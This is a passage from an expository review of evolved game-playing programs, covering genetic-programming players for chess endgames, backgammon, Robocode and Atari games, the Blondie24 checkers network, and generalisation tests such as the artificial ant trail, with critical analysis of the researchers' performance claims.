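| Population | 80 | 128, later 50 linked groups | 256 | 15 parents and 15 offspring |
| Generations | 150 to 250 | 500 | About 400 in the best run | 840 |
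| Opponents during selection | Other evolved players | Pubeval (a handwritten program) or other evolved players | Three handwritten tanks | Other evolved networks |
| Looking ahead | One move, plus a few features that look further | One move | None | Four moves, later usually eight |

### Scoring a chess position

Hauptman and Sipper's *GP-EndChess* covers endgames in which both sides have the same pieces: a king and either one rook, two rooks, a queen, or a queen and a rook. Each game started from a random legal position in which no piece was under attack.

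A handwritten program lists every position the player can reach with one legal move, an evolved formula scores each one, and the program plays the move that leads to the highest score. Each player has three formulas, for positions where it is ahead, level or behind. The formula for losing positions is smaller, on the grounds that aiming for stalemate and avoiding exchanges takes less complicated reasoning.

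The inputs were 32 features of the board. Twenty were fairly simple, such as the king's distance from the edge, the number of enemy pieces under attack, or whether the player was making a fork (one piece threatening two). The other twelve were closer to what a human player looks for, such as whether an enemy piece could be captured without retaliation, whether a piece was pinned, or whether the opponent could give mate on the next move. The functions that combined them were "if", "and", "or", "not" and "smaller than". To take an invented example, a formula might return 500 if the player's queen is safe and the player can capture a piece without retaliation, and otherwise return the number of moves open to the player's king.

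Hauptman and Sipper left out arithmetic because the chess players they consulted found logical tests a more natural way to judge a position, and because arithmetic had sometimes produced enormous numbers that hid finer distinctions.

Sipper and colleagues report that they built this framework over several rounds, with early runs using basic inputs such as the material count. They then consulted a chess master and rewrote the features so that a high value was always good for the player. After further consultation, they added the mate-in-one test, forks and safe captures, and split each player into three formulas. Much of the chess skill therefore came from the inputs, which evolution arranged.

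Each player's fitness was based on games against about five randomly chosen rivals from the same population. Opponents played each starting position twice, swapping colours, so that a lucky position helped both equally. Checkmate earned the most points, a material advantage fewer, and a draw only a few.

Every ten generations the researchers tested the best player on two opponents that had no part in selection. One, called "Master", was a strategy they had written themselves on the advice of strong players, the highest-ranked being an International Master rated 2400. It used the same functions and features as the evolved players. The other was Crafty, a conventional chess program rated 2614, which is grandmaster level, that had finished second in the 2004 world championship for computer speed chess. A win counted 1 point, a material advantage ¾, a draw ½ and a loss nothing.

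With king, queen and rook on each side, the best of 50 runs averaged 0.63 against the Master strategy. Players that specialised in one endgame also scored nearly even against Crafty. The group then evolved players on all the endgames together, and the best of 20 runs had these results:

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Material advantage | Draws | Remainder | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
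| Master strategy | 150 | 6% | 2% | 68% | 24% | 0.415 |
| Crafty | 50 | 2% | 4% | 72% | 22% | 0.41 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. Against Crafty, for instance, the average is 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.41. The evolved player won one game in 50, was ahead on material at the end of two, drew 36 and presumably lost the other eleven. These results come from the peak of the best run, so a typical evolved player did worse.

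The draws are less impressive than Crafty's rating suggests. Rook against rook is normally a draw between competent players, so a program can draw with a grandmaster-level opponent by avoiding blunders, without playing at that level itself. The draws are still an achievement, because the formulas began as random ones and Crafty mated them constantly in early generations.

The 0.63 against the Master strategy is more informative, because that strategy was built from the same features and the difference comes mostly from how they were combined. Evolution combined the experts' concepts better than the researchers had by hand in that one endgame, but worse in the mixed endgames. Hauptman and Sipper go too far in concluding that their programs came to play as well as high-ranking humans, because a master who gives advice about features does not play chess by adding them up one move ahead.

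The generalisation test used new positions and two new opponents, but the same combinations of pieces as in selection. Bishops and knights were left for future work. The players had also evolved without pawns and had no features for them.

Another weakness of the evolved players, described in *Let the Games Evolve!* (Sipper, 2011), was that they examined each position so thoroughly that a deeper search would have taken far too long. The group therefore evolved the search procedure itself, on the task of finding a forced mate within a given number of moves. On the hardest problems, the evolved procedure examined 47% fewer positions than Crafty.

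### Backgammon with and without a teacher

Backgammon suited this one-move approach better because the dice allow so many continuations that deep search is impractical. Two players race their pieces around the board, and a piece standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start.

In *GP-Gammon*, Azaria and Sipper (2005) gave each player two formulas, one for when the sides could still hit each other and one for the race after they had passed. The contact formula could test whether a particular point held a lone piece, a block or a taller stack. It also had five inputs that described the whole board, including the distance each side still had to travel, the total risk of being hit, and how well each side's barrier held the other back. The race formula could only count the pieces on each point. Functions for both included addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons and "if". The evolved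 players relied on the whole-board inputs, some of which would play very weak backgammon if used alone.

Azaria and Sipper then compared two ways of scoring the players while keeping nearly everything else the same. In one set of 20 runs, every player played 100 games against a fixed teacher, Pubeval, a free program that researchers used as a common benchmark. In the other set, the players competed against each other in a knockout tournament with 50 games per match, and a player's fitness was higher the longer it stayed in the tournament.

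Pubeval seemed to work as a teacher at first, since the best players scored over 60% against it during selection. When Azaria and Sipper retested them over 1,000 games against the same opponent, with new dice rolls, they dropped well below 50%. Suppose all 128 players in a population really win 45% of their games. Over 100 games, their scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The luckiest of the 128 will typically score 2.6 standard deviations above the average, or about 58%, so luck could explain most of the apparent skill.

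Coevolution did better against Pubeval than training on Pubeval did.

| Method | Score against Pubeval over 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Pubeval as teacher, 20 runs | Below 50% |
| Coevolution, one population, 20 runs | 45.1% to 56.8%, averaging 52.0% |
| Coevolution on a borrowed computer cluster | 58% for the best player |
| Coevolution, 50 linked populations, 7 runs | 59.1% to 62.4% |

The 58% is the main result of the conference version, which Azaria and Sipper also titled *GP-Gammon*. The 62.4% comes from their longer journal paper, for which they ran 50 populations in parallel. Every tenth generation, each population sent four players to each of three neighbouring populations.

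Azaria and Sipper attribute the result to the variety of opponents. A player that only ever meets one opponent with fixed habits settles into a passable answer to those habits, whereas a changing population forces it to cope with many styles. That is plausible, but the scoring may matter just as much. Random formulas lose heavily to Pubeval, so their early scores barely differ, while every knockout match has a winner. A champion among 128 players must also win seven matches in a row, which is harder to do by luck than having one good run of 100 games. Computing effort doesn't explain the difference, because a knockout takes 6,350 games per generation (127 matches) and training against Pubeval takes 12,800.

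Pubeval had some influence on the coevolved results. Every five generations, the four fittest players played it over 1,000 games, and the highest scorer of the whole run became that run's champion. If the published scores come from those same games, they are slightly inflated. However, a score of about 60% over 1,000 games has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and all seven runs with linked populations scored high enough to stay above 50% after any reasonable correction.

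### How good was Pubeval?

Pubeval was only a moderately good backgammon player. Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote it and set its weights from a database of expert preferences. It is a linear function that weights the pieces on each point and adds up the results, so the value of a piece on one point can't depend on what stands on another. This is a serious handicap in backgammon, where players need to block and hit each other's pieces.

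For comparison, Tesauro's Neurogammon was a neural network that used handmade features and learned from recorded expert games. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* puts it at a "strong intermediate level of play". Pubeval, which had neither a neural network nor handmade features, was probably no better. Neurogammon's self-taught successor, TD-Gammon, reached the level of the world's best human players.

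Azaria and Sipper never tested their players against programs of that class, saying that TD-Gammon and its commercial rival Jellyfish had no suitable interface. They also call 62.4% the highest result to date, but the table behind this claim leaves out Tesauro's 1992 networks. Tesauro had already benchmarked these directly against Pubeval in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), a reply to an earlier coevolution experiment. He reported that the coevolved player, HC-Gammon, fell substantially short of his networks. He suggested that the simple search behind HC-Gammon had found only a linear approximation to good play, even though its network could have represented more.

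HC-Gammon is also the basis for the claim that GP-Gammon was strong by human standards. HC-Gammon won 40% of its games against Pubeval and had also played visitors to a website, winning 58% of those games if abandoned games count as wins and 38% if they don't. Azaria and Sipper reason "by transitivity" that GP-Gammon, which scored 62% against Pubeval, must be a very strong player compared with humans. Each step of this argument is weak. Nobody knows how good the visitors were, and judging by these figures, they abandoned between a fifth and a third of the games. A program that did better than HC-Gammon against Pubeval also wouldn't necessarily do better against people. Testing GP-Gammon against people would have been much more convincing.

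### A tank in four lines

In Robocode, evolved programs could compete directly against human-written tanks, because programmers entered their tanks in a public league every week. In *GP-Robocode*, Shichel, Ziserman and Sipper chose the HaikuBot division, where two tanks duel and each tank's code may contain at most four semicolons. Other divisions limited code to 250, 750 or 1,500 bytes, or to 14 lines, and one had no limit.

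The handwritten scanning loop and the three commands for moving, turning and aiming took up all four lines, leaving none for firing. The researchers therefore made firing a function that could be used inside the formulas, so a tank could shoot while calculating where to move. When a formula called `Fire(x)` with *x* above zero, the tank fired a shell of power *x* and the function returned 1. Otherwise, the tank did not fire and the function returned 0.

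Shichel and colleagues give two rather contradictory accounts of the size limit. They chose the division because genetic programming naturally produces long lines, but then describe a size limit as a handicap because evolved code is full of junk. The first account seems more accurate. A limit on semicolons doesn't restrict the length of a formula, but it rules out much of the step-by-step bookkeeping that a human programmer would normally write.

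Fitness came from three rounds against each of three tanks near the top of the league. The basic measure was the tank's share of the points, but in early generations most tanks scored nothing at all and so had an identical fitness of zero. The researchers added a small constant ε to both halves of the fraction:

*fitness = (ε + own points) / (ε + own points + opponent's points)*

With ε set to 1 for illustration, a scoreless tank that concedes 50 points gets 1/51 and one that concedes 100 gets 1/101. Selection can therefore favour the tank that concedes fewer points, even before any tank can hit an opponent. A round lasted about a second, so the best run took 256 hours of computing, which the group spread over up to 20 machines. To reduce the role of luck, every tank in the final generation then fought 100 rounds against each of twelve opponents, and the group entered the winner in the league.

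The evolved Robocode program came third of 27 at its first attempt, on 9 October 2004, when people had written all the other entries. Sipper and colleagues report that it came second of 28 in two later contests, and Sipper reports that it came first of 28 in June 2005.

In the full league table for 1 January 2005, the evolved tank came second, but it was one of a group of good, closely matched entries well behind an exceptional leader. The league ranked tanks by their results against randomly chosen adversaries. The leader had a rating of 543, the evolved tank 220 and the next tank 192. The leader won 91% of its rounds and the evolved tank 64%, and five of the seven tanks directly below the evolved tank won a larger share than it did.

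The league was a fair test of generalisation to new opponents, because most of its members had played no part in the evolution. Three had probably been used in selection, and some of the twelve opponents used to make the final choice may also have come from the league. Earlier runs against a single opponent had always produced a tank that could beat it, but that tank usually lost to others, even poor ones.

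Coevolution failed in Robocode, although it had been the better method in backgammon. Shichel and colleagues found that coevolved tanks behaved primitively and lost easily to handwritten ones. Following an earlier researcher's suggestion, they argued that sitting still is the best strategy in the first generations, because clumsy tanks tend to lose energy when they fire or move. Breeding from idle tanks then removes the code for moving and shooting from the population. This can't happen in backgammon, because the dice force both players to move and every game produces a winner. They proposed starting with handwritten opponents and switching to coevolution once the tanks had some basic skills, but left this for future work.

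### A checkers network that started with very little

All three systems began with inputs that experts had helped choose or a programmer had carefully prepared. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel tried to do without such inputs.

Their neural network took the 32 playable squares as numbers: 1 for the player's own piece, −1 for an opponent's, and a larger value for a king. The first layer had 91 nodes, one for each square block of the board from 3×3 up to the whole 8×8. These blocks encoded which squares are neighbours, but not why that might matter. Two more layers followed, and the output was a score between −1 and 1 for the position. The difference in material also went straight to the output, and was the main piece of checkers knowledge in the design.

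Evolution started from 15 random networks. Each produced one offspring by small random changes to all its weights, and sometimes to the value of a king. All 30 then played against randomly chosen rivals for 1 point per win, 0 per draw and −2 per loss, and the best 15 survived. Each network received only its total score, with no information about which games it had won or which moves had been good. Chellapilla and Fogel saw no sign of the cycling that can make coevolved players get worse. They stopped after 840 generations, which took 126,000 games and six months on one desktop computer, and kept the best network.

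During evolution, a standard handwritten search looked four ply (single moves by one side) ahead, but the researchers mostly used eight for the test against people. They entered the network's moves themselves on a gaming website and didn't tell opponents that a computer was choosing them. Over 165 games the network averaged a rating of 2045.85, which put it in the "expert" class and above 99.61% of the site's rated players. An earlier network, described in *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 1999), had reached only 1750 after 100 games.

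| Opponent's rating | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 84 | 20 | 11 |
| 2000 to 2199 (expert) | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 2200 and above (master) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

This was the broadest test of generalisation among the four systems. Every opponent was new and human, and the search depth differed from the one used in selection. The network's ability carried over to games against ordinary players but not to games against masters.

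Some of that strength comes from the search rather than from evolution. To check this, Chellapilla and Fogel had the network play 14 games against a program that also searched eight ply ahead but evaluated positions only by counting material. With a stronger program finishing the undecided games, the network won 10, drew 3 and lost 1. They put its advantage at about 400 rating points, but that ignores the draws. Counting draws as half, the same formula gives about 265. When both programs had equal time, the simpler one could usually search two ply deeper, and the network won 8, drew 4 and lost 2. That is an advantage of about 160 points with draws included, though the sample is too small to be statistically convincing. The network had apparently learned something about position beyond the material count, but a handwritten search with no evolved knowledge would also beat many people.

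Chinook, the best checkers program of the time, was rated 2814. Its creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, pointed out in HPCwire (2000) that it had been built on human expertise from the beginning. It had handmade features, a library of grandmaster games, and a database with the exact outcome of every position with up to eight pieces. Chellapilla and Fogel admit that their network could not compete with it. The Checker Maven's *Review of Blondie24* (2004), written by checkers enthusiasts, found Blondie24 nowhere near world class and doubted even the expert-level claim, but conceded that the program "doesn't do that badly".

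Chellapilla and Fogel do claim that their method has one advantage over Chinook, its flexibility, because evolution can adapt the program's play to stronger opponents and invent unorthodox tactics. The network was frozen during the 165 games, so adapting it would mean evolving it again, which took six months the first time.

### The "human-competitive" label

Sipper's group described its players as "human-competitive", a term John Koza and colleagues had defined by a list of eight criteria. The relevant criterion requires a result to win or hold its own in a regulated competition with human contestants, which can include programs written by humans.

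GP-Robocode did well against human-written tanks in a real league whose rules its developers had not set. But it competed in only one small division of a hobby, where the tanks had just four lines of code.

GP-EndChess and GP-Gammon never played in a regulated competition or against humans. In chess, the "human-competitive" label depends on a strategy the researchers wrote themselves and on a large number of draws with Crafty. In backgammon, it depends on the transitivity argument, and "competitive with a mid-level program" would be a fairer description of GP-Gammon. Sipper reports, however, that the three games earned the group two awards for human-competitive results, in 2005 and 2007. Blondie24 has a better claim to competing with humans than either program, because it played 165 games against people.

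A later project used the term "human-competitive" loosely. In lose checkers, the normal rules apply but each player tries to get rid of all their own pieces. Inverting the usual material count works very badly in this game, and some programmers had resorted to scoring unfamiliar positions at random. Sipper therefore argues that any good scoring function for it is human-competitive. His evolved players beat opponents that searched considerably deeper, but those opponents scored undecided positions at random. Beating random scoring has some value in a difficult game, but it is an odd basis for calling a program human-competitive.

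Koza's group valued a high ratio of what the machine delivers to the intelligence that people put in. Sipper and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the difference between the two is what counts, so designers should supply as much knowledge as they can and then see whether evolution adds anything worthwhile. Neither quantity has units, so one can't literally be subtracted from the other, but some experiments come close to measuring the difference. Examples are the 0.63 result against a strategy made from identical features and Blondie24's margin over the material counter. Both suggest that evolution made a real contribution, but a smaller one than the results against Crafty or the website's players alone would imply.

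None of these evolved programs is strong by current standards. Lookup tables now play all of GP-EndChess's endgames perfectly, and neural-network programs play backgammon better than any person. The best Robocode tanks written without a code limit would easily beat a four-line one. In checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play from both sides ends in a draw.

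Sipper and colleagues compared their three frameworks and found that the functions were much alike, mostly ordinary logic and arithmetic, and could probably be standardised. The inputs differed considerably between games and contained most of the human knowledge. The researchers concluded that no standard set of inputs was possible and that the best option was to make it easy for a designer to add new ones.

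## Evolved programs that play video games from the screen

Sipper's group gave its evolved players inputs that people had prepared for each game. In 2017 and 2018, two groups evolved programs that played old Atari games without such inputs. The programs received the picture on the screen and returned a joystick action, so evolution had to select programs that used the parts of the picture that mattered. Stephen Kelly and Malcolm Heywood at Dalhousie University in Canada used the tangled program graphs (TPG) mentioned earlier. Dennis Wilson and colleagues, most of them in Toulouse, used Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), in which a list of numbers encodes a program.

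Both groups used the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator of the 1977 Atari 2600 console. It supplies the score and a screen of 210 by 160 pixels, and accepts 18 actions, which are combinations of joystick direction and fire button. All the games share this interface, so one framework can work for all of them. The benchmark was DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that DeepMind had trained on 49 Atari games in 2015.

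### Programs that bid for control

In *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, Kelly and Heywood (2017) first shrink the picture by dividing the screen into 42 × 32 = 1,344 tiles, looking at half the pixels in each, and reducing the colours to eight. Each colour has a value (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128), and a tile's number is the sum of the values of the colours in it. A tile with only the colours worth 1 and 8 gets the number 9. The programs do arithmetic on these numbers as if they were quantities, although each number is just a label for a combination of colours.

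Each program is a short list of instructions that calculates a single number, its bid, from what is on a few parts of the screen. An invented example starts from zero, adds the value of tile 700, subtracts the value of tile 12, and flips the sign if the result is smaller than the value of tile 300. If those tiles hold 40, 9 and 50 respectively, the result is 31, which is below 50, so the bid is −31. If an enemy then leaves tile 300 and that tile's value falls to 2, the bid becomes 31.

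Each program also points to either a joystick action or a team of other programs. To choose an action, all the programs in the starting team (the root) bid, and the highest bidder wins. If the winner points to a team, that team's programs bid on the same screen, and this repeats until a winner points to an action. The table traces one decision, using invented bids.

| Team | Bids and where they point | Outcome |
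|---|---|---|
| A (root) | 2.1: left; 7.4: team B; 5.0: fire | Go to team B |
| B | 8.8: team A; 6.3: team C; 1.2: up | Team A has already had its turn, so go to team C |
| C | 0.4: right; 3.9: up and fire | Press up and fire |

Programs compete only within their own team, so it doesn't matter that the winning bid in team C is lower than the losing bid for "fire" in team A. The rule against visiting a team twice prevents endless loops. Every team must also keep at least one program that points to an action, so a decision always ends.

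Evolution starts with 360 separate teams of two to five programs, whose programs all point directly to actions. In each generation, the computer deletes the worse half of the root teams and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors. There is no crossover, but mutation can add or remove programs, change their instructions, or change where they point. A program whose target changes has an even chance of pointing to another existing team instead of an action. Graphs grow in this way, and an old team can become part of several new ones. The search alters only root teams, so a team inside a larger graph stays as it was.

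Selection acts on the score of the whole graph, not of each program, and a program disappears when no surviving team uses it. If all the programs bid in one pool, a program that bid high on every screen could outbid the useful ones.

In *Scaling Genetic Programming to Challenging Reinforcement Tasks through Emergent Modularity*, Kelly (2018) argues that the graphs grow as large as the game requires. In a control run with random scores, they hardly grew. However, a large graph does not prove that a program has learned a demanding skill, since the largest champion in his results, with 403 teams, never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, the game it played.

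### A program written as a list of numbers

*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of CGP in which a program is a row of 40 nodes. Each node applies a function to one or two inputs and passes on the result. An input can be another node's result or one of the screen's three colour layers (red, green and blue), each a full grid of pixel values.

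Four numbers between 0 and 1 define each node. Two determine its inputs, one determines its function, and one sets a parameter. One more number for each joystick action determines which node supplies that action's output. For a game with all 18 actions, a program with 40 nodes is therefore 40 × 4 + 18 = 178 numbers.

Suppose a node has the numbers 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75, and can choose from ten inputs and fifty functions. (The real rule for choosing inputs is slightly more complicated.)

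1. 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which rounds down to input 0, the red layer.
2. 0.40 × 10 = 4, which selects input 4, some other node.
3. 0.55 × 50 = 27.5, which rounds down to function 27. Suppose this is the average, which needs only one input and ignores the second.
4. The parameter runs from −1 to 1, so 0.75 becomes 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The node multiplies its result by this.

The node therefore returns half the average value of the red layer. The program fires if this node supplies the output for "fire" and no other action has a higher output.

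The roughly fifty functions include arithmetic, comparisons, statistics such as the average or the spread, and operations that cut out or rearrange part of a grid. Most must accept both single numbers and grids, because evolution can connect any node to any kind of input. When an action's output is a grid, the framework averages the grid. Connections can run backwards to a limited extent, which lets a program carry a value from one moment to the next. The graph stays fixed during play, unlike in self-modifying CGP, a variant whose programs can rewrite their own graphs.

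The search is much simpler than the one for TPG. It keeps a single parent and makes nine altered copies, redrawing about 10% of the numbers that describe nodes and 60% of those that choose outputs. A copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Many of the 40 nodes aren't connected to any output, so mutations to them don't affect play. These mutations can accumulate until a later one connects the node, and earlier studies found that having unconnected nodes helps the search.

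A run ends after 10,000 evaluations, far less play than TPG needed. Each TPG generation introduced about 180 new graphs, which played at least five episodes each, so a run of 800 generations took more than 700,000 episodes.

### Scores beside the neural networks

Kelly and Heywood first tested TPG on the 20 games in which DQN had scored less than 75% of a professional human games tester's score. TPG beat DQN in 15 of them and the tester in seven. This choice of games favoured TPG because they were DQN's weakest. Kelly then tested TPG on all 49 of DQN's games. TPG scored higher in 27 and lower in 21, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In the other 29 games, where DQN had done well against the tester, TPG won 12 and lost 17. Kelly found no statistically significant difference between TPG and DQN across all 49 games.

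The table shows eight games from the two studies. The "later networks" column gives the best score among the five newer neural-network players in Wilson and colleagues' comparison.

| Game | Human tester | DQN | Later networks | TPG | CGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,736 | 23,270 | 40,835 | 43,353 | 57,400 |
| Centipede | 11,963 | 8,309 | 4,881 | 34,732 | 24,708 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 328 | 2,930 | 8,144 | 782 |
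| Asteroids | 13,157 | 1,629 | 5,093 | 3,051 | 9,412 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 2,311 | 2,251 | 5,156 | 2,568 |
| Boxing | 4.3 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 38.4 |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 401 | 767 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 57,997 | 164,766 | 1,407 | 2,320 |

Results vary widely from game to game. CGP had the best score of any artificial player in eight of the 56 games in Wilson and colleagues' table, and tied for the best in one more. In Breakout and Star Gunner, both evolved players scored very poorly. By 2018 the newer networks also scored much higher than DQN in those two games, so matching DQN already meant matching an older standard.

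Smaller differences in the table mean little, because the TPG score comes from the best of five runs, the CGP score is an average over five, and the DQN score comes from a single run. Test conditions differed too. For Ms. Pac-Man, Kelly lists 3,210 for Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, while Wilson and colleagues list 1,241 for the same method. Wilson and colleagues had also tuned CGP's settings on nine games, including Kung-Fu Master and Centipede, two of its best.

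### Small programs, long training

TPG had a much clearer advantage in how much computation it needed to play. Kelly calculates that a single layer of DQN uses about 1.6 million weights for every decision. The TPG champion for Ms. Pac-Man had 197 teams but visited only about five per decision, executing 603 instructions on average. Across the 49 games, the average ranged from 71 instructions in Tennis to 2,346 in Q*bert.

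The programs also left much of the screen unused. The Ms. Pac-Man graph used 95% of the tiles overall, but only 19% in a typical decision. In Battle Zone, a tank game with large targets, the whole graph used 24% of the tiles and made little use of the radar display at the top of the screen. It still scored 47,233, compared with DQN's 26,300. Kelly measured the programs making 758 to 2,853 decisions per second on one ordinary processor and gives a figure of five per second for DQN.

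Each TPG run still took up to two weeks per game to train on a single processor core, compared with 12 to 14 days on a graphics processor for DQN. Kelly claims in the abstract that TPG has an advantage of several orders of magnitude in "sample efficiency", meaning how much play a method needs to learn. But according to the thesis itself, TPG usually needed more than the 50 million frames DQN had used. TPG did need less calculation, taking at most 4 × 10^11 operations to overtake DQN in the 27 games it won, while one layer of DQN needed 8 × 10^13 in training, about 200 times as many.

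Even with so little calculation, a search can take two weeks because it involves playing so many games. Wilson and colleagues say that running the games was the most demanding part of their own search. They believe CGP could match its results much faster than other methods on comparable hardware, but they did not measure this.

### Crouch, punch, repeat

Some of the highest-scoring programs used very simple strategies. In Kung-Fu Master, where the player walks along fighting off attackers, Wilson and colleagues' best program mostly crouched and punched, with an occasional step to the side. It usually chose the punch based on the average value of one colour layer, a very crude summary of the screen. One of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand, scored better than with normal play, and adopted it for good. Kelly found a single team of TPG programs that had also evolved to crouch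 and punch.

In Centipede, the player shoots at insects descending the screen. In the first generation of a TPG run, before any selection, one program pressed "up, right and fire" on every frame and scored 12,890, more than either DQN or the human tester. An early CGP program did much the same in the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, without using the picture. Later programs in both systems learned to dodge but generally kept to their corner or edge. TPG's best score more than doubled during evolution.

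These strategies are loopholes of the sort Eurisko found in the Traveller rules. Some Atari games have a safe place or a dominant attack, and a player can score well by sticking to it. Beating the human tester is therefore weak evidence of skill in such games, since the tester presumably tried to play Centipede as its designers intended. In an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues cite, Hausknecht and colleagues evolved neural networks on several kinds of input for 61 games. Networks that received only a fixed stream of random noise did best in seven games, while those that received the raw pixels did best in five.

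In both groups' experiments, the emulator added some randomness by repeating the previous action instead of the program's chosen one on about a quarter of frames. This disrupts a memorised sequence of precisely timed moves but does not affect a program that always presses the same buttons.

Wilson and colleagues blame the way evolution scores players. Fitness is the total score for a whole episode, so an action that is good on average can beat a more complicated policy that is still clumsy. Once the simple policy dominates, small changes to it usually lower the score. They suggest rewarding programs for behaving in new ways, but leave this for future work.

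In other games, the programs did respond to what was happening. In Boxing, the CGP program followed its opponent around the ring and pinned it against the ropes with a series of jabs. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between floating blocks of ice. The TPG champion in Kelly and Heywood's *Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs* (2017) spent about 1,000 frames building the igloo, then about 200 more walking to the door and going in.

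Kelly traced which teams were active during one game of Frostbite. Only one side of the graph was used for the first 5,922 frames. Then the game changed its colour scheme, and the other side came into use. Kelly presents this as a sign that the graph can divide up a long task. It also suggests that the program's behaviour was closely tied to the colours it had evolved with.

### One agent for several games

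All the scores above come from programs that evolved separately for each game, so they support the claim that one algorithm can produce players for many games. Kelly and Heywood distinguish this from the claims that one agent can play several games it evolved on and that an agent can play a game it has never seen.

One experiment evolved TPG on three games at once to test whether a single agent could play several. Every ten generations, the computer picked one of the games at random, and only scores in that game counted until the next pick. The best player of each game was protected from deletion, so the population could not completely lose a skill while another game was active. The programs received no input identifying the game on the screen.

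In one group of games (Centipede, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man), a single graph beat DQN in all three, although DeepMind had trained a separate DQN for each. In the other group (Asteroids, Battle Zone and Zaxxon), there was no statistically significant difference between the best graph and DQN. Kelly and Heywood chose these graphs by their scores in the same test episodes they reported, so the reported scores are probably a little high.

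Kelly then chose the best graph during training and tested it afterwards, which is a cleaner procedure. He took the 15 games in which TPG had beaten all the other screen-based methods and divided them alphabetically into five groups of three and, separately, three groups of five. In three of the three-game groups, one graph matched DQN in every game. In the other two, the best graph managed two games and one. The five-game groups yielded graphs that matched DQN in five, four and three games. The most successful had these scores:

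| Game | Five-game graph | DQN, trained on this game | TPG, evolved on this game alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 3,644 | 3,805 | 12,850 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 25,393 | 23,270 | 43,353 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,312 | 2,311 | 5,156 |
| Private Eye | 4,000 | 1,788 | 15,028 |
| Time Pilot | 7,270 | 5,947 | 13,540 |

Kelly counts Krull as a match because the graph reached about 90% of DQN's level. The 2018 prize entry for this work, Kelly and Heywood's *Emergent Solutions to High-Dimensional Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, simply claims that a five-game player beat DQN. As the last column shows, the five-game graph scored between 27% and 64% as much as the specialists, though its search had a quarter of the population and half the time. Only one of the five runs produced a graph this good.

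Of the 32 teams active in this graph, two contributed to all five games and the rest to between one and four, so the games shared some teams but also relied on more specialised ones. Playing several games depended on combining teams. When Kelly prevented programs from pointing to other teams, no run produced a multi-game player, and the best result could play only Kung-Fu Master. Mutation does not change teams inside a graph, which probably helps preserve what they do while a different game is active.

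Researchers have since used TPG beyond Atari. Kelly, Smith and Heywood (2019) report competitive results in VizDoom, a version of the first-person shooter Doom, and *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs* (2024) applies the method to drones. Motors need continuous values rather than a choice from a short list of joystick actions, so in *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) the bidding ends at a group of programs that each calculate a value for one part of the action. One stage of learning produces the individual behaviours, and another learns how to combine them. This lets a single graph handle a wider range of tasks, but they are still tasks included in its training.

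### A game the agent has never seen

General video game playing, the field of the General Video Game AI competition, aims to produce agents that can play unfamiliar games. An agent gets no practice on a game before its evaluation, so it must already have some general competence. Kelly and Heywood did not design TPG for this, but they tested their specialist programs on games the programs had never played.

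Programs evolved to play one game failed almost completely at others. Kelly and Heywood tested champions evolved separately on Centipede, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. They averaged 35,264, 5,358 and 7,920 in their own games, and between 0 and 2,191 in each other's. The champions for Asteroids, Battle Zone and Zaxxon did no better in each other's games. All three are shooting games, but the same joystick action can have quite different effects in each. Pulling down makes the ship in Asteroids vanish and reappear at random, puts the tank in Battle Zone into reverse, and makes the plane in Zaxxon climb.

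Kelly repeated the test with the 15 specialists from his larger experiment, trying each on the other four games in its group. He found one success in the 60 pairings. The program evolved on Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, beat DQN at Private Eye, a detective game. This success was modest, because DQN had scored only 1,788 at Private Eye, where the human tester scored 69,571. The Private Eye specialist showed no comparable ability at Time Pilot.

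## What happened when maps, tracks, randomness or bodies changed

The Atari specialists failed at almost every game they had not evolved on, but switching games is one of the most severe changes a program can face. A new trail, race track or level is a milder change because the inputs, moves and rules stay the same. When researchers tested evolved programs under several such changes, some lost almost no performance while others collapsed, and in a few cases the experiments show why.

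### An ant on a single trail

The oldest example is the original artificial ant task, described in *The Genesys System*. The ant has to follow a crooked, broken trail of black squares across a grid whose opposite edges join. The turns, gaps and jumps get harder along the way. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population followed the trail almost perfectly.

Koza made the task a standard problem for genetic programming, using a course called the Santa Fe trail, which has 89 pieces of food on a 32-by-32 grid. A program combines three moves (turn left, turn right, step forward) with a test for food ahead and an instruction to do several things in order. The computer runs the program repeatedly until time runs out, and fitness is the amount of food eaten. Spalek (2016) notes in *Fitness-based Adaptive Control of Parameters in Genetic Programming* that the ant sees only the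 square in front of it. When the trail breaks off, the ant sees no food and has to follow a fixed routine.

The Santa Fe trail is hard to complete even once. Spalek ran standard genetic programming with 500 programs for up to 150 generations and never got an ant that ate all the food. A perfect score therefore looked like an achievement in itself, and it was easy to overlook that the programs were selected on a single trail without being tested on any others.

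Kuscu (1998), in *Evolving a generalised behaviour*, argued that an ant evolved this way is very likely to depend on the peculiarities of its trail. For example, a hypothetical ant might step forward if there is food ahead and otherwise turn right to look. If it finds food there, it steps onto it. If not, it turns back to its original direction and steps forward.

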